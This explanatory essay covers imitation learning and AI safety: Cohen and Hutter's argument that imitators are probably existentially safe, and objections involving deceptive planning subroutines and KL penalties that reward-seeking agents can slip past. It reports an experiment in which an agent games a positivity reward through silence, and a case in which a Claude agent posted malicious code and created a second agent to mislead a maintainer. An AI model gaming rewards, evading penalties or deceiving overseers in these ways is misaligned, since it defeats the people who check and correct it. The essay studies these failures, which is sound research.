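Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, tested how much a learned reward adds to cloning. Their reward depends on only eight features of an answer: its length, its mix of topics, and another model's scores for helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters to answer adults and children differently. A judge model then compared its answers with the original model's. The table gives its win rates, leaving out ties:

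| Training | 500 demonstrations | 4,000 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 57.9% | 79.0% |
| Learned reward | 64.6% | 72.1% |
| Cloning, then learned reward | 65.5% | 85.8% |

With few demonstrations, the learned reward did better than cloning. With more, it worked best after cloning, which suggests that cloning had not used everything in the demonstrations. After cloning, rewarding the helpfulness and harmlessness scores directly lowered the win rate to 73.8%, so the gain didn't come from those scores alone. On a second model, rewarding the scores directly did better than the learned reward, at 75.9% versus 61.8%.

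The same experiments show how an inferred goal can go wrong. When Wiliński and colleagues learned the reward once and then kept it fixed, it favoured longer answers. The model's answers averaged 574 tokens after cloning, but training on the fixed reward lengthened them to 1,480, and the win rate fell to 58.1%. Updating the reward as the model changed kept the length near 648 tokens. Because the reward had only eight named features, they could find the cause by reading its weights, which would be much harder with a large reward model.

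Other projects apply the idea to reasoning. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) trains a model to produce expert-like answers while a critic learns to tell them from the experts' own. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) also trains a model and a critic together, using reference answers with no record of how anyone reached them, so the model has to develop reasoning that the demonstrations don't contain. In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) instead use experts' written reasoning to infer a reward for the reasoning steps.

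These results show that learned rewards can improve a model's work, but not that they capture what people want. The demonstrations in Wiliński and colleagues' main experiments came from GPT-5.1, so those experiments didn't test whether the rewards capture a person's goals. People wrote the fixes and stories in two of Damani and colleagues' experiments, but nobody asked them what they were trying to achieve. An employer could test an inferred goal by finding a case where the candidate goals lead to different actions, such as an urgent invoice that arrives while the purchasing system is down, and asking the head of accounts what the assistant should do.

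## Whether imitating people makes an assistant safe

Even if nobody can say exactly what people want, an assistant that imitates people might be safe because it behaves as they do. A clerk sometimes pays the wrong bill but doesn't try to seize control of the bank. Cohen and Hutter (2025) extend this idea to much more capable systems in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*.

They argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people who did would accept human extinction. A system that took control and then let humanity die out would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of anyone, and easy to tell from a person. An advanced imitation learner will probably imitate people well, so it probably won't do this. In their view, anyone who predicts otherwise has to explain carefully how training could produce such a poor imitation.

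The conclusion covers extinction but not ordinary harm, since a perfect clone of an embezzler would embezzle. The claim that a bad imitation is easy to detect also needs qualifying, because rare actions barely affect the cloning loss. If a model has a one-in-a-million chance at each step of doing something no person would do, its average loss rises by only a millionth of a nat, but over a million steps it has a 63% chance of doing it at least once.

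Taking control of humanity would require a long series of coordinated actions, which random errors in imitation would not produce. Anyone who argues that an imitator might take control therefore has to explain why its departures from human behaviour would all serve one goal.

### Whether perfect planning is simpler than human planning

In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, Krueger (2019) suggested that a flexible model that favours simple explanations and learns to imitate human decisions should come to approximate the process behind those decisions. That process involves planning, but the model may learn to plan differently from people.

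"Get the invoices paid correctly" is a simpler description of a clerk's work than "get the invoices paid correctly the way this clerk does", which has to include the clerk's habits, lapses and limits. A model that learned the simpler description would search for the best possible way to reach the goal, which for many goals might include taking control of anything that could interfere.

Cohen and Hutter reply that a system clever enough to take over the world should be able to tell human planning from perfect planning. Even very thorough human work, such as agonising for hours over the wording of a paper, looks nothing like taking over the world to guarantee the result.

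A small calculation supports them. Suppose the description of a perfect planner is 1,000 bits shorter than that of the human-like explanation, and the learner halves an explanation's initial weight for every extra bit. The perfect planner then starts with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times the weight. Suppose also that the clerk sometimes takes actions that have a probability of 0.5 under the human-like explanation but only 0.001 under the perfect planner. Each such action cuts the planner's lead by a factor of 500, so 112 of them eliminate it.

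A combined explanation would survive this test. It supposes that the clerk plans like a person in every situation in the recordings, but like a perfect planner in some situation outside them. Cohen and Hutter call such explanations "curiously cumbersome" because they have to specify where the behaviour changes. That makes them less plausible but doesn't reduce their weight to zero.

Neural networks also don't weigh explanations this neatly. A network might learn to plan in general before it learns the limits people put on their plans, and it would be more dangerous until it learned those limits. Cohen and Hutter expect an advanced learner to correct this if a small change would explain the data better. Developers could also avoid most of this danger by deploying only fully trained models.

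Cohen and Hutter have the stronger argument when an imitator has finished training on varied recordings. Their argument is weaker for situations unlike any in the recordings, where the preference for simple explanations is the only reason to doubt the combined explanation.

### Whether an imitator could contain a planner with its own aims

To predict how a clerk will recover an overpayment, a model may have to work out the clerk's plan itself. Some researchers therefore expect an advanced imitator to contain a subroutine that plans, and worry that this subroutine could pursue aims of its own.

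Cohen and Hutter answer that planning something is different from doing it. A planning subroutine takes a goal, a list of available actions and a description of what each action does, and produces a plan. If it plans as the clerk would, the plan helps the model predict the clerk's next action. In an assistant, software carries out the predicted action, but that action is a step in the clerk's plan, not in a plan of the subroutine's own.

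A harder version of the objection adapts a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. In this version, the subroutine has a lasting goal and can tell that it is in training. It lets the model imitate people accurately until deployment so that training won't change it, and then pursues its goal. Tests on held-out recordings would not reveal the problem, because the model would pass them all.

Cohen and Hutter give two reasons to doubt this. One is that the subroutine doesn't need to represent its own effects on the world outside the computer, because it exists only because it helps the model predict, and its work ends with each prediction. A version that did represent those effects would be more complex and no better at predicting people.

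The other reason is that training would tend to replace such a subroutine or turn its parameters to more useful work, such as spotting exceptions. During training, the subroutine's only contribution is to approve the output of whichever part of the model imitates people, and a component that always answered "yes" would do this equally well. Cohen and Hutter concede that this is not "a knockdown argument", partly because it depends on the design of the network. If the planner and the imitator share the same parameters, the argument has to be made more carefully.

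The first reason applies best to plain cloning, in which every screen in the training data resulted from a person's action. In DAgger and on-policy distillation, the model's own actions determine what it encounters next, so its training data includes evidence that its output has effects. Language models' training data also includes a good deal about how companies train and deploy them. Cohen and Hutter accept that an imitator may have learned a lot about the world, but maintain that representing its own effects would still add complexity. They don't say how much and offer no experiment, so this exchange is less settled than the one with Krueger.

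Cohen and Hutter also discuss an objection that applies only to models that continue text. Such a model might treat its own output as part of a story about a superintelligent AI, and continue the story until the AI takes over. They reply that human authors can describe a takeover but can't write a plan that would work, so an imitation of them couldn't either. Their argument covers only plans beyond human ability. People can write working malicious software, so an imitation of them could too.

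### What people would do with more power

When Grilo (2024) posted an earlier version of the paper on a discussion forum, a commenter objected to its first premise. The commenter argued that no human has ever been able to take control of humanity, so history offers no evidence of what a person would do with that much power, and that some people would surely misuse it. The commenter agreed that imitators are probably safe, but only because they are unlikely to become that powerful.

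Another participant replied that most people lose interest in more wealth and power beyond a certain point, so a good imitator would stop there too. The commenter doubted this and guessed that more than one person in ten would take ten trillion dollars without others' consent if they could keep and spend it.

The criticism refutes the premise about control, but not the premise about extinction, because someone who seized power would usually want people to rule and would die too if humanity went extinct. Permanent tyranny would also be a catastrophe.

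Cloning makes the problem worse in one respect, because it reproduces how often people do things. Suppose one clerk in a hundred would steal if they could not get caught. A faithful clone of the whole group would steal in 1% of such cases. If 10,000 companies used it, and each gave it one such opportunity, about 100 of them would lose money. An employer can replace a dishonest clerk with an honest one, but every copy of the clone has the same 1% tendency. Copies that work much faster than any clerk may also have opportunities that no demonstrator had, so the recordings would not show how people act when they get them.

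### When imitation is only the first stage

Cohen and Hutter limit their conclusion to imitation. They think agents that plan over long periods, including those trained by reinforcement learning, are much more dangerous, because developers train them to be as competent as possible rather than as human-like as possible. Most current assistants go through both imitation and reinforcement learning, so the argument doesn't directly cover them.

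At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Paul Christiano warned about the second kind of training. He said that if development continues as rapidly as possible, the chance of an AI takeover within three years is "something like a coin flip" (Wells 2026, *Driverless*). According to *'Sock puppets'* (Field 2026), he and the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton are concerned that this training rewards a high score rather than real help, and that models are learning to game the grading.

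Christiano's example was a Claude agent that posted malicious code on GitHub during a safety evaluation. It then created a second agent that posed as a user of the software to persuade the maintainer that the code was acceptable. The incident doesn't show which stage of training was responsible. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he expected better graders to help for the next few generations of models, but gave no current approach more than a 50% chance of controlling superintelligence.

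Developers commonly try to limit such behaviour by penalising the model for moving away from its imitative starting point, as OpenAI did with WebGPT. Training then maximises

average reward − β KL(agent ‖ imitator),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, describe the policy that does best under this rule:

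π*(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z.

Here π₀(x) is the probability that the imitator gives to an output x, r(x) is the reward for x, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. An output with zero probability under the imitator keeps zero probability, however high its reward. But suppose the imitator gives an output a probability of one in a million, and r/β is 14 higher for that output than for every other. The factor e¹⁴ is about 1.2 million, so the trained agent produces that output 55% of the time. The penalty's reliability therefore depends on how reliable the imitator's tiny probabilities are.

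### How a learned imitator weakens the penalty

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows that those probabilities can be much too high. A penalty for departing from a real, trusted person would keep an agent from doing anything that person never does. In practice, the penalty compares the agent with a model that has learned to predict people, and staying close to that model doesn't guarantee staying close to the people themselves.

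Suppose the clerk never sends a payment to an unconfirmed bank account, but the imitator gives this a probability of 1%. The divergence of the clerk from the imitator is only 0.01 nats, so the imitator looks excellent by this measure. An agent that copies the imitator exactly incurs no penalty, but its divergence from the clerk is infinite because it sometimes sends payments the clerk never would.

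Better training can lower that 1% in familiar situations. In a new situation, a careful imitator still has to give some probability to actions the clerk wouldn't take, because it lacks the evidence to rule them all out. Simple behaviour is especially hard to rule out, because simple explanations start with a higher probability. Behaviour that earns nearly the maximum reward can be simple in this sense, since "do whatever earns the most reward" is a short instruction. Reinforcement learning can then make this behaviour common.

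The proof uses an ideal imitator that considers every computable explanation of the demonstrator and gives shorter programs more weight. For any explanation of how the clerk behaves, there is another that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event, then predicts that the clerk will seek the maximum reward. If the change adds Δ bits to the program, the second explanation starts with at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the first. The event has never happened, so every recording fits both explanations equally well and their relative weights stay the same.

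An agent that waits for the event and then pursues reward therefore incurs a total penalty of at most about Δ ln 2 nats, or 14 nats for a change of 20 bits. It incurs this penalty only once, however long it keeps acting afterwards. More training data helps only by making simple events less likely to be unprecedented, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this improvement is extremely slow.

This new explanation is the same cumbersome kind that Cohen and Hutter dismissed in their reply to Krueger, but the two positions are compatible. An imitator acting alone would rarely follow an explanation with so little weight, whereas reinforcement learning searches for whatever earns reward and can increase that weight.

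Nobody can build the ideal imitator, so Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with a language model, Mixtral-8x7B. They trained an agent to write a teacher's side of a conversation, while the original model wrote the student's replies. The reward, from 0 to 1, was another model's rating of how positive each reply sounded. They limited the agent's total divergence from the original model to 10 or 20 nats over a 256-token conversation.

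With an allowance of 20 nats, the agent, acting as the teacher, learned to say nothing. Its empty messages tended to get empty replies, which counted as neutral and earned 0.5. The first few silences used much of the allowance, but after that silence was the predictable way to continue and used little more. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which left room for more replies and so more reward. With 10 nats, its behaviour changed in the same direction, but it stayed silent less reliably.

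GPT-3.5 Turbo compared the conversations and chose the original model's teaching over that of the 20-nat agent in 88.7% of comparisons, and over that of the 10-nat agent in 84.7%. Lengthening the conversations without raising the total allowance did not make silence less common, and with 20 nats it made silence more common. A limit that looks strict per token can therefore still allow a permanent change in behaviour.

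An allowance of 10 nats lets an agent always do something that the original model does in about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly answer a student with silence. If they are right, the agent behaved less like real people than like the model that imitated people, but Cohen and colleagues did not check this against real conversations.

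The experiment supports only part of the theory. Silence is a simple behaviour, but its simplicity doesn't come from earning a high reward, so the claim that reward-seeking behaviour is itself simple remains untested. The harm was also mild, and the model is old. Still, the result fits the arithmetic experiment by Damani and colleagues, in which a model kept cheating under every token penalty they tried.

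### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the principle "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do". The agent would have to stay close to a more cautious imitator that asks a person whenever it is unsure what that person would do. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) had already designed such an imitator in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*.

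Their imitator keeps many candidate models of the demonstrator and updates their weights each time the demonstrator acts. It shortlists the most plausible models and gives each possible action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. If the shortlisted models disagree, these minimums add up to less than 1, and the imitator hands the decision to the demonstrator with the remaining probability.

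With two models of a clerk on the shortlist, the calculation might look like this:

| | Familiar invoice: pay | Familiar invoice: call supplier | New bank details: pay | New bank details: call supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Model B | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Imitator acts alone | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

This imitator asks the clerk about 2% of familiar invoices and 70% of those with new bank details. An ordinary imitator would average the two models and pay many invoices with new bank details without asking.

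As long as the true model of the clerk is on the shortlist, the imitator is guaranteed to be no more likely to take an action on its own than the clerk would be, so it never does anything on its own that the clerk would never do. This also repairs the penalty, because a penalty based on the cautious imitator is never weaker than one based on the real clerk. Suppose model A is correct and an agent always pays invoices with new bank details. The agent's divergence from the clerk is 0.1 nats, but its divergence from the cautious imitator is 1.6.

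The method doesn't require the task to restart, whereas DAgger needs many practice runs. That suits work such as dealing with clients, where nobody can undo a damaged relationship. The imitator keeps learning as it works, and the probability that it asks for help tends towards zero.

Making it very likely that the true model stays on the shortlist greatly loosens the limit on how often the imitator can ask. A model stays on the shortlist if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every more plausible model. If the true model starts with weight w, it stays on the shortlist throughout with probability at least 1 − α/w. If w is one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires α = 10⁻⁸. For two possible actions, the theorem then limits the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking to about 5 × 10³¹. The imitator could ask at every step and stay within that limit for more steps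 than any office assistant would take in practice.

It did far better in a toy example, in which a travel agent passes on the restaurant preferences of three fussy clients. The imitator started with about half a million candidate models and asked for help roughly 487 times in 32,768 steps. Most steps involved no client request, and it asked for help on about 4% of the steps that required a decision. No client left in any of 20 runs.

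The guarantee also requires the true demonstrator to be among the candidates, and Cohen, Hutter and Nanda acknowledge that a computer model of a person will always differ somewhat from the person. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version for large language models. Several trained models could replace the shortlist, much as in DADAgger, but they might share mistakes. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this substitute where an error could be catastrophic.

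Staying close to what a person might do also limits what an agent can achieve. A commenter on Cohen and colleagues' forum summary pointed out that people might welcome a cure for malaria even if they would never have taken some of the steps towards it. Cohen and colleagues accept this limit, and expect their approach to allow performance somewhat above the human level but not the best possible. Such an agent also needs someone available to answer its questions. If nobody is there when the bank details change, it has to leave the invoice unpaid.
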